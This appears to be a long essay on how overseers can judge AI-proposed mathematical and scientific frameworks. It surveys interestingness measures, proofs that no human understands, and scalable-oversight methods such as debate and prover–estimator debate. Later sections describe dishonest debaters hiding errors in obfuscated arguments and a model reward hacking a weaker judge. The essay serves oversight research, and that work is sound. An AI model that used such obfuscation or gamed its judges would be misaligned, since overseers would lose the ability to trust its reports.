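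Language models' judgments agree with people's on average but seem to be based on different reasons. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people recruited online to rate contest problems and compared their ratings with those of twelve language models. Agreement between the models' average ratings and the human averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two random halves of the human group agreed with each other at 0.72, so the best models did about as well as one could hope.

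However, the models' ratings varied much less than people's and tracked difficulty far more closely. The match between how interesting and how difficult a problem seemed was 0.47 for the average person and at least 0.9 for the reasoning models. Such a judge might undervalue a new framework because it made hard problems easy. The models also agreed poorly with people about problems that other models had written. Even the best match was only about 0.11 on the same scale, which could have been chance. These were contest problems, so the models might compare differently with researchers judging research mathematics.

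Overseers could also train a measure of how interesting an idea is instead of asking a model for its opinion. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that constructs new definitions from old ones, such as divisibility from multiplication. A language model wrote and revised short scoring programs for choosing which definitions to develop further. The best of these led to more discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields than scoring rules written by hand. But the system received a reward only when it reached a concept on a list of well-known ones, so it would have received none for an idea that no human had ever had.

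New definitions are harder to judge than new theorems. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether a computer could tell which results in Mathlib its contributors had listed as the main ones. Given one listed theorem and one unlisted theorem from the same field, a language model picked the listed one 76% of the time. A formula based on features such as the length of the statement and the depth of the proof was right 78% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 81%. Adding how often later proofs used the theorem did not improve the formula.

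For definitions, the language model was right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The formula was right 61% of the time. Later use was the most accurate, at 68%, though it had added nothing for theorems. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. The language model was from 2024, and a current one might do better. But no feature of a definition's form that Gangloff measured predicted how much people would later use it.

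Abouzaid and colleagues had no concrete proposal for measuring how well AI systems find frameworks, but testing one existing definition is easier. Before seeing Proposal B's definition, mathematicians could choose a set of problems they want solved. An AI prover would then attempt the problems twice with the same amount of computing, once with B's definition and four hundred theorems and once without them. If it solved more problems with them, B would have reduced the search, which is what Asvin G. asks of a good concept.

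This test would miss any value B has for questions nobody has asked yet. Gangloff suggests keeping a new definition provisionally and judging it by its use. The overseer should count only use by people and systems with no stake in B, because the system that proposed B could easily write another thousand theorems using its own definition.

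## Whether acceptance requires human understanding

An AI prover might solve more problems with Proposal B's definition than without it, even if nobody could explain why the definition helps. Some mathematicians and philosophers would not accept the definition without that explanation. Others point out that people already rely on theorems, chess moves and medicines that nobody fully understands. The two groups often have different kinds of understanding in mind, since a person can know that a result holds without knowing why, or know why without being able to build on it.

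### Knowing that, knowing why and extending a result

The first four odd numbers, 1, 3, 5 and 7, add up to 16, which is 4 × 4, and the pattern continues forever. Someone can learn that it does by checking a proof in Lean, but drawing the pattern in dots also shows why. One dot is a 1 × 1 square, and adding an L-shaped layer of 3 dots along two of its sides makes a 2 × 2 square. The next layer needs 5 dots, the one after that 7, and so on. A person who can extend the idea might then build up a cube in layers of 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots, where the running totals are cubes (1 + 7 = 8, 8 + 19 = 27 and 27 + 37 = 64).

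Some theorems have been proved but not explained. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) reports that the proof takes up about 200 terabytes. The proof gives no reason why the limit is 7,824.

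The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in a similar state when Alpöge released it, since he wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who works with Lean, calls the gap between knowing that a result is true and being able to explain it an "understanding debt". His paper *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that mathematicians have to close this gap because methods "only travel through minds". That was true while only people did mathematics, but an AI system might now apply a method to a new problem without any person understanding it, as the prover in the test of B would.

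### The case for requiring understanding

Terence Tao made the best-known recent case for human understanding in a July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. In the essay based on it, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) starts with the crude goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises it each time it proves inadequate. People who pursue this goal will produce many false solutions, so someone must verify them. Nobody learns from a verified proof that nobody can follow, so someone must also explain it clearly. Even a clear proof does little for the field until other mathematicians have digested and accepted it. Finally, textbook writers restate the result in its natural generality and replace the first proof with the right one.

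Tao expects AI to speed up the early stages far more than the late ones, so proofs will appear faster than people can absorb them. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof is incomplete until some person can explain it well, even if a computer has verified it. By this rule, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still incomplete on the day the checkers accepted it. Accepting this does not require doubting the theorem, because the rule concerns what mathematicians still have to do.

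Tao adds that an explanation can be too smooth. When people write up a proof, they usually signal which parts they found hard, for example with an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. An AI system may present the routine and difficult steps as equally easy. Tao learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers, and he reproduces a page that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young.

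Tao limits his analysis to problem solving and says that building theories needs a separate one. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) gives a reason to think that understanding matters even more in building theories. He describes a theorem of his that took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which it was easy to state, and an overseer who checked only the proof would have assessed neither.

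In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make a different argument, about the kind of reason a proof gives for believing a theorem. A reader who follows the proof does not have to take anyone's word for it. The philosophers hold that proofs have historically made this possible by being intelligible and shareable, meaning that mathematicians can grasp the ideas and pass them on. They concede that mathematicians in practice trust each other outside their own specialities, but anyone can in principle go back and check a proof.

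That principle has often failed in practice. Fukui recounts that Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, found serious errors in his own published work years later. The errors had survived because few people check the technical arguments of an author they trust. Someone who reruns a checker on Alpöge's proof relies less on other mathematicians than most of Voevodsky's readers did, but has to trust the checker.

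Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton reject unreadable proofs more sharply. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and reusing its proof. They concluded that formal verification of computer programs would never give the same kind of confidence. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. They object that a formal statement may not capture the problem, that a checker is software that itself needs checking, and that an unreadable proof is of no use even if it is correct.

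They illustrate the first with Euler's formula, that the number of corners of a solid minus its edges plus its faces is 2. Euler had in mind solids without holes or cavities, but nobody in 1750 had the vocabulary to say so. A picture frame breaks the formula, and so does a cube with a cubical hollow, which gives 4. Mathematicians argued over such "monsters" for about a century before they found a definition that made the theorem correct. No proof checker could have found it for them, because they were still deciding what they wanted to prove.

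Their evidence against checkers is weaker. They cite the papers OpenAI withdrew as a sign that the automated process is fragile, but Xena notes that none of the three retracted papers came with Lean code. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but the results of 2026 have refuted this prediction.

The objection about usefulness is too strong for theorems. Many results assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis, including one about Gary Miller's quick 1976 test for whether a number is prime. If the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every composite number n fails the test for some base below 2(ln n)². For a 100-digit number, this means trying at most about 106,000 bases. Alpöge's release covers those functions, so the guarantee is now unconditional, and a programmer can rely on it without reading the proof.

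The objection is much harder to answer for a framework. Someone can know that B's four hundred theorems are true and still not know what to do with the new objects. As a practical test, DeMillo and Lipton suggest that AI developers submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions from the floor. An overseer could ask the same of anyone who proposes a framework, and bar the speaker from getting help from the AI system during the questions.

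### The case against requiring it

Mathematicians can all understand a proof and still miss a mistake in it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Kempe's work was still valuable. Heawood used its main idea to prove that five colours are enough, and the eventual proof for four colours built on it too. Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable as a source of knowledge, and Kempe's work is a good example. But an overseer who had to know whether four colours were enough could not have relied on Kempe's proof.

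Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken settled the question in 1976. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, one could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours do not use. So the smallest counterexample contains no such country. Appel and Haken listed arrangements of countries such that every counterexample must contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show, by more complicated versions of the same argument, that the smallest counterexample cannot contain any of them. Yu and Jia report that the list had 1,936 arrangements and that the computation took thousands of hours.

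The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Traditional proofs were surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read and follow the whole argument. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this one, so people who accepted the theorem were relying partly on an experiment with a machine. Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who revere a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes his proofs, but later he only announces that he has checked a result, and the others accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had much the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

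Tymoczko compared accepting a computer proof to accepting a result because Simon, a brilliant mathematician, says it is true. Georges Gonthier weakened this comparison in 2005 by completing a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Coq checks every step mechanically, so the reputation of whoever produced the proof no longer matters. The comparison still applies when an AI system assures an overseer that a new axiom is true or a new definition is deep, because no mechanical check can confirm either claim.

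Computers have also verified a result whose proof human referees could not fully check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of it but could not check all the computations. Hales then led a project that finished a formal proof in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. Someone with those priorities has little reason to wait for an explanation before accepting a formally verified proof.

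Strictly requiring human understanding would also permanently exclude some theorems. Gödel's speed-up theorem implies that some theorems of a given theory have no proof in it short enough for a person to read in a lifetime. Yu and Jia propose a compromise in which every reader gets a summary short enough for them and close enough in meaning to the full proof. But they admit that there is no agreed measure of closeness and that some proofs may have no such summary. A summary that omits most of the proof's steps also gives the reader little reason to believe the theorem, so the reader would still depend on the checker.

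Outside mathematics, people often rely on things they cannot explain, such as chess engines. Carter gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people take although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Similarly, Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not work out its main mechanism until 1971.

Aspirin blocks an enzyme that exists in two main forms. Knowing this mechanism then helped chemists design drugs that mainly block the form involved in inflammation and are gentler on the stomach. Merck withdrew one of these drugs, rofecoxib, in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The chemists had a good explanation, but it left out this risk, which only the trial revealed.

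An engine wins or loses thousands of games, and doctors can compare patients who take a drug with patients who do not. In both cases people have a long record of results under the same conditions in which they plan to use the engine or the drug. An overseer with such a record can do without an explanation. Proposal C's most important claim has no such record, and a new axiom has no equivalent of winning a game.

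### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

If people could learn an AI system's concepts, an overseer might not have to choose between refusing a framework and accepting it blindly. The best-known experiment on this used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint that led to a journal article in 2025, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

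AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so they could measure how strongly a position shows the concept. To find the concept behind a plan, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it searched but did not choose. They looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher at each step, and preferred the one that used the fewest numbers from the list.

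Most directions found this way would be familiar or useless, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in a collection of human games. They also required that another AI agent, which did not know the concept, could learn it and use it to choose better moves. For each remaining concept, they turned positions that showed it clearly into puzzles.

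The grandmasters first attempted some of the puzzles unaided. They then saw the moves AlphaZero chose, with some of its calculations, before attempting new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no verbal explanation of the concepts and had to generalise from the examples. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board where the fighting is, but AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and regroups its pieces on the other side.

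All four players found AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing its solutions than before. That is encouraging, but four people are too few to support much. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen. The study also compared the players with their own earlier performance, so practice with this style of puzzle could account for some of the gain. The researchers deliberately chose exceptional players because they thought such people were the most likely to grasp the new ideas, so an overseer cannot assume that ordinary experts would do as well.

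Scoring was also easy in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so agreement with its moves is a reasonable sign that a player has learned something true. With a new framework, agreement with the AI system would show only that people had learned to think as it does, so an overseer should score learners on problems whose answers people can confirm without the framework.

In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people will not understand AI systems with their existing vocabulary and should coin new words. These would name either machine concepts that people need to learn or human concepts that people want to teach machines. To show that this was feasible, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied.

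In later work, Hewitt and colleagues asked a model to describe what such a word meant to it, then replaced the word with the description to see whether it had the same effect. Sometimes it did, even though a person would see no connection between the two. An overseer could use the same test on an AI system's explanation of its own concept. Passing would show only that the explanation works on the model, so a person would still have to try it to see whether it works for people.

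A word can also name something that nobody understands. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes finding a pattern inside a model from saying what it represents. Researchers might locate a pattern, measure when it is active and alter it to change the model's behaviour, yet still have no human concept that fits it. Whether current models contain such patterns is an open question. If Proposal C's property were such a pattern, engineers could measure and manipulate it reliably but could not reason about when it should fail.

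### Mochizuki's theory

In the grandmasters' case, the teachers had good examples and the learners wanted to learn. Spreading a framework can go badly even among people, as it did with the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory. In August 2012 Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, released four long papers that developed the theory and used it to claim a proof of the abc conjecture.

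The conjecture concerns whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, and c is larger than d. The conjecture says that for any ε > 0, c exceeds d^(1 + ε) in only finitely many cases (O'Neil, 2012, *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*). So although the proof used a new framework, its conclusion was stated in terms every number theorist knew.

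Mochizuki's strategy relates two copies of a number system by a map that preserves multiplication but not addition. Squaring is a simple example. The squares of 2 and 3 multiply to 36, which is the square of 2 × 3, but they add up to 13, while the square of 2 + 3 is 25. Taking N-th powers multiplies the logarithm of a number's size by N. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) explains that the theory aims to show that a certain logarithmic size nevertheless stays the same, apart from a small error. If N is 10 and the error is at most 18, a logarithmic size h satisfies 10h ≤ h + 18, so h is at most 2. An upper bound of this kind on the right quantity would imply the abc conjecture.

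Few outsiders could follow the papers, which used many new terms and relied on Mochizuki's earlier work. O'Neil argued within months that anyone claiming a proof must convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to work it out for themselves. Mochizuki's supporters organised workshops and wrote surveys, but most experts still could not tell which step they needed to check.

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded that it fails at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, where the crucial inequality appears. They objected that the argument compares sizes measured on several copies of the real numbers, and that one cannot match up the copies consistently. One route through the comparison multiplies a size by the average of 1², 2², 3² and so on up to some limit (11 if the limit is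 5), while another leaves it unchanged. Correcting for the difference would make the inequality too weak to prove the conjecture, and Scholze and Stix thought that no small change could fix the proof.

Mochizuki replied that they had equated objects that his theory keeps separate. He agreed that the mismatch arises within a single number system, but said that his proof does not work within one. In 2021 his own institute's journal published the papers, but this changed few minds. Fukui notes that Mochizuki is the journal's chief editor but that a special committee made the decision without him.

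The most careful outside examination is by Project LANA (2026), a group that includes Hoshi and several Lean experts. The group translated each part of Scholze and Stix's diagram into its own simplified version of the theory. It agreed with them that the routes do not match and that forcing them to match would ruin the result. But it found that Mochizuki's intended argument does not use that diagram. On its reading, he calculates one quantity in two ways on the same side of the map, and the proof depends on the two constructions agreeing for some suitable choice of auxiliary set. The group considers this claim "not manifestly false" but has not proved it.

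The exercise also exposed vague terms. Mochizuki says that certain objects are "linked", which seems to mean that a structure-preserving match exists between them. Project LANA points out that such a match exists between any two objects of that type, so the claim is trivially true until someone makes it more precise.

Mochizuki wrote in April 2026 that the disputed logic is simple and that he wants to use Lean mainly to communicate it. He describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians will not study the theory without some confidence that it is correct, and cannot gain that confidence without studying it. His group's code for the disputed step was still a skeleton. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reported that the project was still suspending judgment in July. Many members thought that the original paper contains no formalisable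 proof, but not all agreed.

The dispute over Mochizuki's theory is the reverse of the Riemann hypothesis case, in which everyone could know that the theorem was true before anyone could explain it. Several people say they understand Mochizuki's theory, but after fourteen years other mathematicians still do not know whether his main theorem follows. A small group's sense that it understands a framework is therefore poor evidence for outsiders, particularly when the group's members learned the framework from the person who proposed it.

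### Whether rival frameworks share a measure

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that rival frameworks can be incommensurable, meaning that their supporters disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a solution, and use the same words with different meanings. For example, mass does not vary with speed in Newton's physics, but it does in some presentations of Einstein's. Kuhn later stressed that people can still compare such theories, and can learn an unfamiliar framework as they would a language, even where no exact translation exists.

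Mochizuki and his critics accepted the same standard for a proof, though their dispute can look incommensurable. He said that they had misread the theory's basic objects, and they said that his distinctions made no difference. But he never asked for new rules of logic, and he and Project LANA both turned to Lean, which would settle the matter if someone completed the code. The two sides lacked a shared statement of the disputed step, which Project LANA has now largely supplied. This counts against the strong claim that rival frameworks have no common measure, and it fits Kuhn's later view that learning a rival framework's language is possible but slow.

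This is only one case, and mathematics is unusually favourable because formal proof provides a standard that does not depend on what either side finds natural. Physicists and doctors have nothing quite like it. The translation is also simplified, so Mochizuki could still object that it leaves out something essential. An overseer should worry more about a framework that changes the rules of evidence, as Proposal C might.

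The translation also took a lot of work. To isolate one step, more than ten people held a series of week-long meetings and many online ones from February 2025 to July 2026. Carter expects AI systems to shorten conceptual revolutions from generations to months or years, and proposes building a "translation layer" between human science and theirs. If a system produced a new framework every week, people could not give each one the attention Mochizuki's received. The proposer should have to do most of the translation, and an overseer could refuse to consider a framework until the proposer has named the steps experts are most likely to dispute.

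### How much understanding to ask for

The overseer of Proposal A can use the axiom's checked consequences about whole numbers without understanding the axiom, as long as there is good evidence that it is consistent. But mathematicians would need to understand the concept the axiom describes before they could judge whether it is true.

Proposal B needs people who can work with its definition. The overseer could adapt the chess experiment by randomly dividing mathematicians into two groups. One would study B's definition and the system's explanation of it, and the other would spend the same time on an established theory from the same field. Both groups would then attempt problems chosen by independent experts, without AI help. If only the first group improved, that would show that people as well as provers can use the concept. The overseer should rely on the scores rather than on how well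 people feel they have understood, since Kempe's readers were satisfied with a false proof.

For Proposal C, engineers who have learned the explanation should use it to predict which networks will fail in tests that nobody has run yet, while a second group predicts from the laboratory data alone. If the engineers with the explanation do no better, they have not learned why the property works. If they do much better, the explanation deserves some weight in conditions that nobody can create for a test, though a good explanation can still leave out the effect that matters most, as happened with rofecoxib.

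## How AI oversight methods work when the judge lacks the concept

Engineers may fail to learn the concept behind Proposal C, or lack the time to try. The overseer could then ask other AI systems to help judge the theory, or assess how far to trust the system that produced it. Researchers in scalable oversight have studied both approaches, but nearly always with judges who understood the question and did not know the answer. It is harder to help a judge who lacks a concept the answer depends on.

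### Judging the work or the process behind it

Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine the book, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or find out who wrote it and how, which Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation. Most people use both. A researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get things right. That reason may be missing with an AI system, so the reader has to check the output itself more carefully.

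Carlsmith's essay also sorts research by the tools people have for checking it. In some work, people can measure progress with a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. In ordinary science, people can run another experiment when they disagree about what the last one meant. In what he calls conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people can only think and argue. His examples include philosophy, futurism and some AI safety research, such as working out how a system might become dangerous. Not all new ideas are conceptual in this sense. Einstein changed the concepts of space and time, but people could test his theory's predictions.

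By this definition, Proposal C is partly conceptual, since no experiment can reproduce the circumstances that matter most. People have a poor record of settling conceptual questions. Carlsmith notes that researchers disagree even about which existing work on AI safety is good, so anyone who wants an AI system to match the top experts must first decide who those experts are.

One reader objected that the categories are a distraction and that only ease of verification matters. This reader argued that in biology, a few people see the right answer early from indirect evidence, then collect more until everyone else has to accept it, while in philosophy nobody ever has to, so bad ideas survive. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification ultimately matters most, but replied that experiments and formal methods are among the main things that make work easy to verify, so whether a field has them helps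 predict where verification will be hard.

John Wentworth, another critic of the essay, raised a harder problem. If he asks a language model whether a piece of research is missing some key concept and the model names one, he can usually check that it matters. But if the model answers that the work looks fine, he can't confirm that nothing is missing. He added that models sometimes fail to mention serious confusions in ideas he shows them.

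Carlsmith answered that, if the AI system isn't deliberately holding back, this is much like asking it for a better neural network design. People can test the ideas it gives them, even though they can't know whether those include its best one. The comparison works for research aimed at improvement, where missing an idea only slows progress. It is weaker for a safety argument, because the missed idea might describe how the network fails.

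Experts could test an AI reviewer by counting how often it finds weaknesses they already know about in safety arguments, just as they could test it with contradictions planted in a set of axioms. But the score would be poor evidence of whether the reviewer can find gaps that nobody yet has the concepts to describe.

### How debate narrows a dispute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to help a judge examine the work itself. Two AI systems take opposite sides, and each earns a reward for convincing a judge who knows less than either of them. The debaters keep splitting the argument until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to decide, so the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument.

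*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from programming. One system submits a long change to a program, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first defends the function by going through the calculation. The second objects to one step, which uses a library of shared code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can check the version without reading anything else.

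Repeatedly splitting an argument in half isolates a mistake quickly when the critic knows where it is. If the argument has a million steps and the critic picks the half with the error each round, they reach a single step in about twenty rounds, since 2²⁰ is a little over a million.

But the splitting has to end in something the judge can decide. Suppose a supporter of Proposal C claims that a network is safe because it has the property that the theory defines. The critic asks why the property matters, and the supporter answers that it rules out a dangerous kind of internal process. If they disagree about measurements of the network, the judge can repeat the measurements. But if they disagree about whether a process is of the dangerous kind, and only the theory defines that kind, the supporter can keep splitting the claim without reaching a part the judge can decide. Carlsmith has a similar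 worry that a large team of ordinary crowd workers would seem badly placed to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it.

Debate can handle a long chain of definitions if the theory ultimately defines its terms by things the judge can measure, because the debaters can replace each term with its definition until only measurements remain. Debate fails when the basic terms have no such definitions, or when the debaters disagree about whether a definition captures what the overseer cares about. In Carnap's vocabulary, debate can help with internal questions, which are asked within a framework, but not with the choice of framework.

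The critic of C can still look for a consequence the judge can check. For example, a network that has the property but attacks its operators in a simulation would refute the theory, and the judge could see this without understanding why the theory failed. If the critic finds no such network, the judge has Wentworth's problem, because the theory may be sound or the critic may be weak.

### Prover–estimator debate

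Ordinary debate can also fail even when the judge understands every word, because the critic has to find the mistake and a dishonest debater can arrange an argument so that nobody can find it. Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

A dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, though it is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the large number's square root into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain a factor, and claims that none of them does. The debater and the critic both know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which. A critic who guesses has a one in ten chance of picking the right range. The debater then divides the chosen range into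 ten, and so on. After six rounds, the chance that the critic has guessed right every time is one in a million.

In prover–estimator debate, the prover splits the claim into parts. The critic, called the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true and no longer has to find the mistake. The prover then picks a part to examine further and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. Later estimates, and the human judge in the last round, determine whether the prover wins.

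Faced with the ten ranges, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of containing no factor while remaining certain that one of them contains one. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the range has no factor, and the prover gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. One time in ten it has a factor, and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

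A prover who doesn't know where the mistake is therefore cannot profit from hiding it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves two guarantees. The first is that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator against which lying gains the prover almost nothing on average, and which does not need vastly more computation, provided that each split has only a few parts. The proof's bound on the extra computation grows at least eightfold with each additional part. The second is that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if the prover knows the right answer to every part that could come up and has a stable argument.

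An argument is stable if small chances of error in its parts cannot add up to a large chance of error in its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed and preferably small number. Suppose an argument claims that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If an argument has a hundred steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step means that some step is always wrong if the errors never coincide.

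Long proofs are therefore poorly suited to this kind of debate. The paper suggests that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The overseer of C could divide the argument for C in the same way. If C has no stable argument, the protocol tends to reject it even if it is true, which is safer than accepting it if it is false.

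The guarantee about training is demanding. For a debate five levels deep with ρ = 4, the theorem guarantees that the trained prover is right more than 95% of the time if each of the honest prover's two conditions fails on no more than about one question in 400,000. Training might work under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover them. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

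Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes admired the mathematics but thought that the protocol left her original problem largely unsolved. She wanted a way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that look just like them, and the protocol rejects both. She also pointed out that models may have learned things that they cannot support with any argument a person could understand.

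Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if the human judges made systematic errors, for example by always rating claims that sound negative as improbable. Irving replied that debate's answers are safe only if people would reach a good verdict by judging every branch of the full argument, and if debate leads to the same verdict. Systematic errors can undermine the first condition before debate begins, though some protocols might withstand some kinds of error.

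A judge who lacks a concept is likely to make systematic errors. If C uses "deceive" in a technical sense and the judge reads it in the ordinary sense, the judge may answer many small questions confidently and get them wrong in the same direction. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists "good human input" among the things debate needs, and the theorems about prover–estimator debate assume that input.

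Training might not produce the honest behaviour that the theorems describe, either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text. The models ended up exploiting weaknesses in the estimator or producing debates that conveyed nothing useful. Both started from a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

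### Experiments with simpler debates

Simpler forms of debate have helped some judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and wrote a hundred pairs of statements about ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. About half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, each defending one statement in three short turns. Before and after reading the debate, participants chose the statement they thought was true.

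In the basic version, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though random guessing would give 50%. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after). Other participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, which is a closer test of whether they had learned something general. They were right 58.4% of the time, but this could have been luck.

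After a debate, 74% of participants who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all participants. An overseer should hesitate to rely on a judge's confidence when the framework is new, because a judge who misreads a technical term may feel just as sure as one who understands it.

Groups did best when Carro and colleagues combined their members' votes and gave confident votes more weight. With this method, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Among language model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that may have been due to chance.

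Discussion among identical AI judges could make their verdicts less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, most clearly with seven judges. Only one judge on a panel may have grasped a new concept, so the overseer should record each verdict before any discussion.

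*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when a critic is useful. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100. In the other two, it made no difference.

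The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that a good critic helped by giving the judge something to check, such as an input that makes a program fail. A judge who lacks the concepts of Proposal C might be unable to check most criticisms of it. The overseer could test this beforehand by mixing genuine criticisms with invented ones and seeing whether judges can tell them apart. If they can't, adding a critic will change whom they believe without making their judgments more accurate.

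Developers can also use debate to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its answers. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

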